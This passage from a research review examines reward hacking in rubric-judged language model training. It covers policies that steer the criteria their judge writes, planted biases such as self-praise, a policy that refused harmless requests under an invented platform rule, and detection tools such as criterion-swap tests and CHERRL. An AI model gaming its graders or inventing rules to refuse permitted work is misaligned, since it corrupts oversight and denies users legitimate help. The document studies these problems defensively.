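The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B this way. The first two columns show win rates after training on general requests. The third shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, after separate training on expert problems.

| Criteria | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 46.4 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Plus criteria drawn from single answers by the initial model | 48.1 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
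| Plus comparisons with the initial model | 54.0 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| Plus comparisons with the previous step | 55.0 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Drawing criteria from a comparison of answers worked better than drawing them from one answer at a time. Part of the gain on AlpacaEval may come from longer answers, since the gain shrinks from about eight points to about three when the benchmark corrects for length.

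Rezaei and colleagues also give a formal argument for adding criteria. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric omits. If $w_I$ is the list of omitted weights, $g_U$ the update direction under true quality and $g_R$ the direction under the rubric, then

$$\|g_U-g_R\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}\;\,\|w_I\|_1$$

The bound gets tighter as the rubric recovers omitted criteria. But it assumes that every added criterion matters to quality, so it no longer applies if the policy's answers lead the rubric writer to add one that doesn't.

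*DR Tulu* gives the rubric writer more information. Before training, the system searches the web for each question, and a language model writes initial criteria from the results. These criteria stay in use throughout training. At every step, the rubric writer reads the question, the existing criteria and all the answers sampled for that question, including the material the policy found. It adds criteria for new strengths and new kinds of bad behaviour, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look more precise. Of the added criteria, the system drops any on which all the answers score the same and keeps those on which the scores vary most.

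Removing the evolving criteria lowered average performance by up to two points, and the gap widened as training went on. Search results also helped when the rubrics were fixed. In shorter runs, the average rose from 54.7 to 55.6 with fixed rubrics written without a search, and to 56.7 with fixed rubrics based on search results. Some of the information needed to write a rubric can therefore come from outside the policy's answers.

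A changing rubric can also make training worse. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts and adapted *DR Tulu*'s method as one of their baselines. The model trained with that baseline scored 70.4 on their fixed test, compared with 72.0 for one trained with an unchanging rubric. Their own method replaces a criterion only when every answer in the group already gets full marks on it. Models trained this way scored 75.8 when the new criteria targeted flaws in the current answers and 74.0 when they rewarded desirable qualities. The baseline might have scored higher if *DR Tulu*'s developers had adapted it themselves, but the comparison suggests that replacing criteria that still separate good answers from bad ones hurts training.

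These studies all measured their final results on fixed tests. This matters because when the rubric keeps changing, a higher training reward may reflect a new standard instead of a better answer, as Chen and colleagues point out.

### Whose answers does the rubric writer read?

The evidence that examples help a rubric writer is strong. It doesn't follow that the examples should come from the policy. In the training runs by Zhang and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues, none of them did. The possible sources differ in how much influence they give the policy:

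| Answers shown to the rubric writer | Can an answer change its own criteria? | Can the policy influence later criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer being scored | Yes, and competing answers may face different criteria | Only if criteria carry over to later steps |
| The whole group sampled for the prompt | Yes, but competing answers face the same criteria | Only if criteria carry over to later steps |
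| An earlier version of the policy | No | Yes, if developers keep updating that version |
| Other models' answers, collected before training | No | No |

*DR Tulu* belongs in the second row. The method of Rezaei and colleagues does too, even when it uses the initial model as a control. This is because o3-mini still reads the current answers, and any of them can shift the shared criteria towards its own strengths.

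Keeping the original criteria limits this influence only if they also keep most of the weight. In the tenant example, suppose the writer keeps all four criteria and adds a fifth, "acknowledges the tenant's worry", which only the evasive answer meets. With equal weights, the evasive answer wins by 0.64 to 0.54, and it wins whenever the new criterion carries more than a ninth of the total weight. Capping all added criteria at a tenth of the total weight would leave the honest answer ahead, 0.608 to 0.595. *DR Tulu*'s rule for keeping criteria would not remove the fifth one, because it separates the answers' scores as widely as a criterion can.

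The rule in *RARE* protects the accuracy criterion as long as some answer loses marks on it. But if the policy learns to get undeserved full marks for accuracy on every answer, this grading error makes the criterion eligible for replacement. Criteria that target flaws give the policy less room to steer than criteria that reward qualities, because an answer can't earn extra marks by displaying the flaw. However, the rubric writer might pick the honest answer's dryness as the flaw.

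If the criteria writer reads only answers from an earlier version of the policy, no answer can affect its own score through the criteria. But the policy can still influence the criteria more slowly, and that influence can build up. Suppose the earlier answers were often reassuring and the writer made reassurance a criterion. Reassuring answers would then score higher, the policy would produce more of them, and the writer would see even more reassurance in the next version's answers. This can happen even if training never rewards an answer for its effect on later criteria. Shan and Shao list such feedback loops among the risks of updating a rubric and a policy together.

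A policy's answers can influence the criteria even if the model writing the rubric doesn't see them when it writes. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), the rubric writer sees only the user's request, but developers train it alongside the policy so that its rubrics keep distinguishing between the policy's answers.

Answers from other models avoid all of this, and they may also be better examples. When RRD used only GPT-4o's answers as samples, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3 to 62.3 percent. With only Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, it was 72.4 percent. GPT-4o had also written the answers being judged, so samples from a different model were more useful here than samples from the same one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is the stronger model, and GPT-4o also wrote the rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from using another model and how much came from better answers.

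### How a habit gets into the reward

*Alignment Tampering* demonstrates the slower kind of influence, using a reward learned from the model's own answers. Researchers at KAIST and MIT first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a request contained the words "can you", about half its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poorer and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 requests by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on pairs of the best and worst answers to each request.

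When two answers had otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4 percent of the time. But better answers tended to contain the word, so only the winner mentioned "AI" in 41.2 percent of the pairs, and only the loser did in 0.1 percent. The reward model learned this association and scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9 percent of similar pairs. After reinforcement learning against this reward, the share of the policy's answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19 to 100 percent.

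Not all of that rise came from the reward model's error. The policy's good answers contained the word, so even a fair reward would make it more common. When the researchers used four outside reward models that slightly disfavoured the keyword, picking the highest-scoring of several answers still increased its frequency. In a cleaner test, they took two ordinary models whose use of the keyword was not linked to answer quality and trained them against reward models built from the same skewed pairs. The keyword rate rose from 10.0 to 21.4 percent in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0 to 15.0 percent in Llama-3.2-3B. These smaller increases are a better estimate of how much the reward models had learned to favour the keyword.

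In another test, the habit spread even when only 5 percent of the preference pairs contained the link. Collecting new answers and retraining the reward model slowed the spread by the fifth round, but the answers also improved more slowly. Reward models designed to resist reward hacking either had the same trade-off or didn't slow the spread at all.

The researchers deliberately built in the habit, and they say it is still an open question whether ordinary training produces one like it. They also used scalar reward models, so extending the result to rubrics is an inference. A rubric should make some habits easier to catch, because a rubric writer has to name the difference between two answers, while a preference between them doesn't include a reason. "Mentions AI" would look odd as a criterion. A habit of acknowledging the tenant's worry would be harder to catch this way, because that would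 look like a sensible criterion.

### Faults that only the current policy has

Answers from other models give a rubric writer examples without giving the policy any influence, so the remaining disagreement is about faults that appear only during training. Other models' answers would hardly have suggested a criterion against refusing harmless requests under an invented platform rule before the policy at Meta and Yale began doing so. A rubric writer that reads the policy's current answers could notice such refusals and penalise them in the same step. *EvoLM* (2026), which alternates between training the policy and training the rubric writer, argues more generally that fixed criteria cannot adapt to a policy's behaviour as it learns.

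Critics can reply that people could notice the tricks themselves and write rules for later answers, as Huang and colleagues did with self-praise. This way, no answer affects the criteria used to score it, and a person can reject a bad criterion before it takes effect. But training keeps reinforcing a trick until somebody finds it, and few developers can read enough answers to find every trick quickly.

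A writer that reads the current answers may also fail to recognise a trick. In the screenshot example, GPT-4.1 read the policy's invented requirements and listed them as the user's own. The two sides disagree about whether, over a long training run, the writer more often exposes new tricks or adopts them as criteria. The studies of evolving rubrics report how good the final answers were, but not how many of the added criteria favoured the answers that had prompted them.

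## How can steering be detected, and what other defences exist?

A team that trains against a judge can usually save the prompts, responses, criteria and scores, which are all it needs to look for steering. It can then have the judge rescore old responses under different criteria. Two of the three tests below are proposals that nobody appears to have published in this form. The third, which changes a criterion and checks whether the verdict changes accordingly, has a published version.

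### Swapping criteria between responses

Suppose a judge has written criteria $C_i$ after reading response $y_i$, and has done the same for $n$ responses to one prompt. The team scores every response under every set of criteria and calculates how much better responses do under their own:

$$H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} r(y_i\mid C_i)-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} r(y_i\mid C_j)$$

The tenant's honest answer scores 0.675 under its own criteria and 0.600 under the evasive answer's criteria, so it gains 0.075 from being judged by its own. The evasive answer scores 0.900 under its own criteria and 0.550 under the honest answer's, a gain of 0.35. The average gain, $H$, is about 0.21. If the criteria didn't depend on the response, $H$ would average zero over many prompts, however much the criteria varied by chance.

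$H$ can be positive even when the policy has not learned to steer the judge. A judge that reads a sonnet may include regular metre in its criteria, and a free-verse poem then scores poorly under them. The team should therefore run the test on responses from both the starting model and the trained policy, and check whether $H$ is higher for the trained policy.

The test can also miss steering. If all eight responses in a group use the same trick, all eight sets of criteria are lenient and swapping them changes nothing. To catch this, some of the criteria need to come from another model's responses. The test also misses lenient readings of a criterion, because swapping transfers only the wording, not the judge's interpretation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) has a judge mark the same response under conservative, neutral and permissive rules, and counts how often the verdict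 stays the same. This check could help, because criteria whose verdicts change leave room for reinterpretation.

*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) reports the nearest published experiment, in which a judge compared the same pairs of responses using different rubrics. On 300 difficult pairs, a judge based on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0 percent of the time without a rubric, 74.7 percent with rubrics GPT-5 rated good and 49.3 percent with rubrics it rated poor. Changing the rubric can therefore change many verdicts. But most rubrics in a broader sample hardly affected the judge's confidence, so a swap test would need many prompts. The experiment used each rubric only on the pair it came from, so it can't show whether rubrics favour the responses that prompted them.

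### Comparing two scores over training

A team can also save responses at regular intervals and score them twice, once with response-conditioned criteria and once with prompt-only criteria. Adding a gold judge helps to interpret the result:

| Response-conditioned score | Prompt-only score | Gold score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat | Flat or falling | The policy is steering the criteria |
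| Rises | Rises | Flat or falling | The policy is exploiting the grading |
| Rises | Flat | Rises | The answers have merits that the prompt-only criteria omit |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The answers are better, or a trick fools all three |

Only the change in the gap matters, because one set of criteria may be more lenient from the start. Averages can also hide steering that affects only one kind of question, so the team should compare scores by prompt. The last row describes a real danger, since the gold score rose in the work at Meta and Yale while the policy was learning to refuse harmless requests. The self-internalization gap, which needs no judge, can show that quality has stopped improving, but not whether the criteria or the marks are the cause.

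### Changing the criterion

Both comparisons assume that the judge uses the criteria in its prompt. If it ignores them, swapping them has no effect, and the team might wrongly conclude that there is no steering. *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence* (Uyar) tests this assumption by keeping two candidate answers fixed and changing only the criterion. Each item has an original criterion, two paraphrases that should not change the verdict, and a changed criterion that should reverse it. A judge shows criterion fidelity on an item if it gets all four verdicts right.

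One task, QA-Key, supplies an answer key and then changes the key. The other, BioRubric, offers two true biographies of the same person. They share one fact and differ in another, such as the person's field, and the rubric determines which of the differing facts counts for more. Uyar tested two open models on 600 items per task:

| Task and judge | Original criterion right | All four right | Reversed correctly, if original right | Both paraphrases right, if original right |
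|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-Key, Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| QA-Key, Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 100% |
| BioRubric, Qwen2.5-14B | 78.3% | 49.8% | 74.0% | 89.6% |
| BioRubric, Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 21.7% | 42.9% | 77.5% |

On BioRubric, Llama looks only slightly less accurate than Qwen on the original criterion but passes the full test less than half as often. Both judges more often fail to react to a new criterion than overreact to new wording.

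Telling the judges more firmly to follow the criterion helped Qwen, which then got all four right on 67.0 percent of BioRubric items. It lowered Llama's score to 13.2 percent, and Llama then chose whichever biography came first 99.4 percent of the time.

Order effects like this can distort the test's results. Uyar shows each pair in both orders and averages the scores, so a judge that always favours the first biography ends up near a tie, and a tiny difference decides the verdict. The judge then seems to reject the criterion when it is following position. In a manual check of 50 BioRubric failures per model under the standard prompt, order explained 34 of Qwen's and 36 of Llama's. But the first two measures still differed by 21.7 points on the items where Qwen's verdict didn't depend on order.

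If a judge fails the test, its written criterion doesn't control its verdict, but that doesn't show that the response does. A judge that passes could still have been steered, because it could be faithfully applying criteria that a response had led it to write. The test is best run first, to find out whether the other two can work.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) applies similar logic to the text being judged. Across seven judges, stability under edits that shouldn't affect the verdict was 0.945, but responsiveness to small edits that should change it was only 0.319. A judge can therefore look reliable partly because it is insensitive to changes in the text.

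### Planting a bias on purpose

It is hard to test a detector without knowing whether a policy is cheating and when it started. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, a controllable environment for reward hacking, to provide this information. It adds a known bonus to an ordinary judge's score, as in the experiments on self-praise and blessing phrases described earlier, and records the score with and without the bonus. Hacking is defined as starting when the gap between the two scores and the share of top-scoring responses with the planted feature have both passed their thresholds. Because any threshold is arbitrary, Wang and colleagues tried twelve pairs and took the most common starting step.

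They separate how easily a policy discovers a bias from how fast it exploits the bias afterwards. A policy discovers features sooner when they accompany good answers, and varying the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 didn't change that pattern. Exploitation depends on whether the policy can produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the chosen words every time, blessing phrases 98.7 percent of the time and self-praise 95 percent, but a required three-part format only 66 percent. The format also spread the slowest, taking about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of top-scoring responses, whatever the size of the bonus.

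The damage showed up on the task itself more than on general benchmarks. Ordinary training on medical prompts raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On instruction-following prompts, the same bonus lowered the score on a related benchmark from 31.7 to 23.7. The Arena-Hard score, however, went from 10.3 to 10.5, so a team that checked only Arena-Hard would have missed the problem.

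Wang and colleagues then built a detection agent, a language model with tools for reading and analysing training logs. It sees the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It compares early and late responses, guesses at a trick, measures how common it is at various training steps and narrows down when it began. The table compares the known onsets with the agent's estimates when it runs on Qwen3.5-plus. The range covers all twelve pairs of thresholds.

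| Prompts and planted feature | Known onset (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Medical, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Medical, blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |

The estimates were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the format run, and none was more than six steps outside the range. The general coding agent Claude Code, running on the same model, was off by 33 steps on average. A simpler monitor that read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The detection agent used about 1.7 million tokens per run, which cost roughly five cents.

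All six runs contained hacking, so the results give no false-alarm rate. The agent also sometimes identified the right time but the wrong cause. A second version of the agent, running on Qwen3.5-397B, dated the medical self-praise to within one step but attributed it to a formatting template.

CHERRL doesn't test steering, because its bonus acts like an extra criterion with the same weight for every response. Researchers could adapt it by using a judge built to ignore accuracy whenever a response contains a certain feature. A detector would then need logs of the criteria the judge applied as well as its scores.

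### Filtering judgments before a vote

Developers can repair rubrics before training, as RubricArmor does, or retrain judges to reject near-empty responses. They can also change how judgments turn into rewards. DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model and C2 still let the judge's side read the responses before writing criteria, and nobody has published a reinforcement learning run against either. The next two methods use criteria written in advance, and their developers did train policies against them.

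The meta reward model is a second network that reads DeepSeek-GRM's principles and critique and predicts whether the verdict is correct. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek trained it on judgments that they had already compared with known preferences. In use, DeepSeek-GRM judges the responses several times, the meta reward model keeps the better-looking half of the judgments, and the system adds up their scores. The table shows average results on four benchmarks for the 27-billion-parameter judge:

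| Judgments sampled | All judgments counted | Best half counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Filtering eight judgments worked better than counting all 32, but it still requires eight full judgments for each set of responses, plus a pass through the second network for each judgment. Sampling in parallel limits the delay, but the developers say generative judges are already much less efficient than scalar models, which hinders their use in large training runs.

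The filter assesses the whole judgment, so it could catch either badly chosen principles or bad marks. However, its training data contained no responses optimised against it, and a policy in training might find responses that mislead both the judge and the filter. The filter can also only choose among the judgments that the judge produces. If the judge drops accuracy from seven of eight judgments after reading the evasive answer, at least three of the four that the filter keeps will lack it too.

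### Why averaging doesn't remove a shared bias

Without the filter, voting relies on errors cancelling. Suppose each sampled rubric gives a response its true quality $q$, plus a bias $b$ that the response causes every time, plus a random error $\varepsilon_j$. The average over $k$ rubrics is

$$\bar r = q+b+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\varepsilon_j$$

If the errors are independent, the last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The bias $b$ stays the same because every rubric comes from the same judge reading the same response.

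Averaging scores across rubrics can even help a policy that steers, because it reduces the effect of the judge's occasional mistakes but makes a frequent mistake almost certain to decide the result. Suppose the judge drops accuracy and completeness in 70 percent of its readings of the evasive answer, which then scores 0.9 instead of 0.55, while the honest answer always scores 0.675. The evasive answer wins 70 percent of the time with one rubric and about 99 percent of the time with the average of eight. If the judge made this mistake in only 20 percent of readings, averaging 32 rubrics would cut the evasive answer's wins from 20 percent to less than 2 percent.

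*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that, on average, a majority vote of 11 judgments was enough to match the majority of 50 from the same judge with 95 percent probability. Repeated voting reduces noise, but it would make a biased judge more consistent without correcting the bias. Combining different judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, which is why *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between judges' errors as a separate part of reliability.

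### A judge that can reject its rubric

C2 trains a judge to recognise a misleading rubric. A generator reads the request and both responses and writes one rubric for the pair. The judge labels the rubric helpful or misleading before it gives a verdict. If the label is "misleading", the system discards that verdict and asks the judge again without a rubric.

The training labels come from ordinary preference data. For each pair of responses, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled 16 rubrics and measured how each one changed the model's confidence in the response known to be better. They kept the most helpful rubric and the most misleading one, then trained the generator to write rubrics like the helpful one and the judge to tell the two apart.

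They tested C2 and an ordinary reasoning judge based on Qwen3-8B on the 300 difficult pairs, using different mixtures of good and poor rubrics. As the share of poor rubrics rose from 10 to 90 percent, the ordinary judge's accuracy fell from 73 to 52 percent, while C2's fell only from 76 to 70 percent. On four standard benchmarks, C2 averaged 78.5 percent and the ordinary judge 74.7. C2 used about 2.5 times as many tokens, but when the ordinary judge was given the same token budget for majority voting, it still scored about two points lower on the one benchmark where they made this comparison.

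C2 addresses the choice of criteria by letting the judge reject a rubric that one response has skewed. This protects less than it seems to, because without a rubric the judge falls back on unlisted standards that it forms while reading the responses, and a policy can influence those too. C2 also does not check the marks separately from the verdict.

Kawabata and Sugawara used C2 to train policies with direct preference optimization on pairs chosen in advance. A policy based on Qwen3-8B reached a length-corrected win rate of 40.9 percent on AlpacaEval, compared with 38.2 percent for one trained with the ordinary judge. This training gives a policy little chance to search for weaknesses, because the policy never gets a score for a new response.

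### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* takes a prewritten rubric and removes a random share of its criteria from the reward at each training step, always leaving at least three. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This is meant to make it harder for a policy to rely on a trick that satisfies one particular criterion.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The table gives averages for the 8-billion-parameter model late in training, on benchmarks it hadn't trained on. Overclaimed criteria are those that only the training judge accepted.

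| Criteria dropped | Medicine, gold score | Medicine, overclaimed | Science, gold score | Science, overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4% | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9% | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2% | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the reward hacking but didn't stop it. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. On medical questions, dropping 60 percent of the criteria was worse than dropping none. Nearly all these results come from single runs.

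On average, dropout doesn't change which responses training favours. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping a fraction $f$ of the criteria multiplies each response's expected lead over the group's average by $1-f$. Responses can therefore still gain from a criterion that the judge marks too leniently. Dropout also adds noise, and it adds more for responses that depend on one criterion. Suppose two responses each lead by 0.2, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten criteria worth 0.02 each. With independent dropout of half the criteria, both have an expected lead of 0.1, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for the first response and about 0.03 for the second. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why the method works, not as an established mechanism.

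Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropping criteria, because one can keep rewarding a trick after the other is dropped. Dropping similar criteria together raised the gold score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science for the largest model. The basic method needs no extra judge calls, and the grouped version only adds a comparison of the criteria's wording before training.

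The researchers also tried the reverse, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's responses. The medical gold score was 27.0, lower than with no intervention. They used a simplified version of that method, but the result suggests a risk for evolving rubrics such as *DR Tulu*'s, which keep the criteria on which scores vary most.

Dropout addresses grading but would do little about steering, because a judge that writes its criteria after reading a response could still write favourable ones before the program removed some of them.

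### Adding criteria one at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) changes the rubric on a schedule. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the weight and the earlier ones share the rest. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, compares responses in pairs on each criterion. A response's score on a criterion is the fraction of the other responses it beats.

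They chose the interval by training each policy on a single criterion. The policies kept improving on their own criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Moving on at that point is meant to capture the improvement before the policy starts to exploit the criterion.

With Qwen3-4B, the full method was still improving after 1,000 steps, while training on a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred. The table separates the two parts of the method. The middle column shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained policy's stories to the starting model's, and the last column shows the improvement on HealthBench from separate medical training.

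| Training | Stories, win rate | HealthBench improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Whole rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | – |
| Criteria added gradually, absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Criteria added gradually, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Most of the gain comes from pairwise comparisons in fiction and from introducing criteria gradually in medicine. Motwani and colleagues suggest that absolute scores already work well for medical criteria because those criteria are easier to verify. When they tried random dropout with absolute scores, the win rate rose to 65.7 percent on these stories but fell from 61.1 to 55.4 percent on another writing benchmark, so dropout's benefits may not carry over to fiction.

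The comparisons take a lot of compute. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so a rubric that has grown to 13 criteria requires at least 364 comparisons per prompt. Motwani and colleagues suggest using tournaments to reduce the compute needed.

Like dropout, this method addresses grading. People write the criteria and a schedule sets the weights, so no response can change either. The policy had more than 1,000 training steps in which to find weaknesses in the judge. Afterwards, three professional annotators preferred its stories to those of the starting model 70.5 percent of the time. Human readers are a stronger check than another language model, but the annotators didn't compare these stories with ones from fixed-rubric training. The evidence that the method beats a fixed rubric therefore comes from AI judges.
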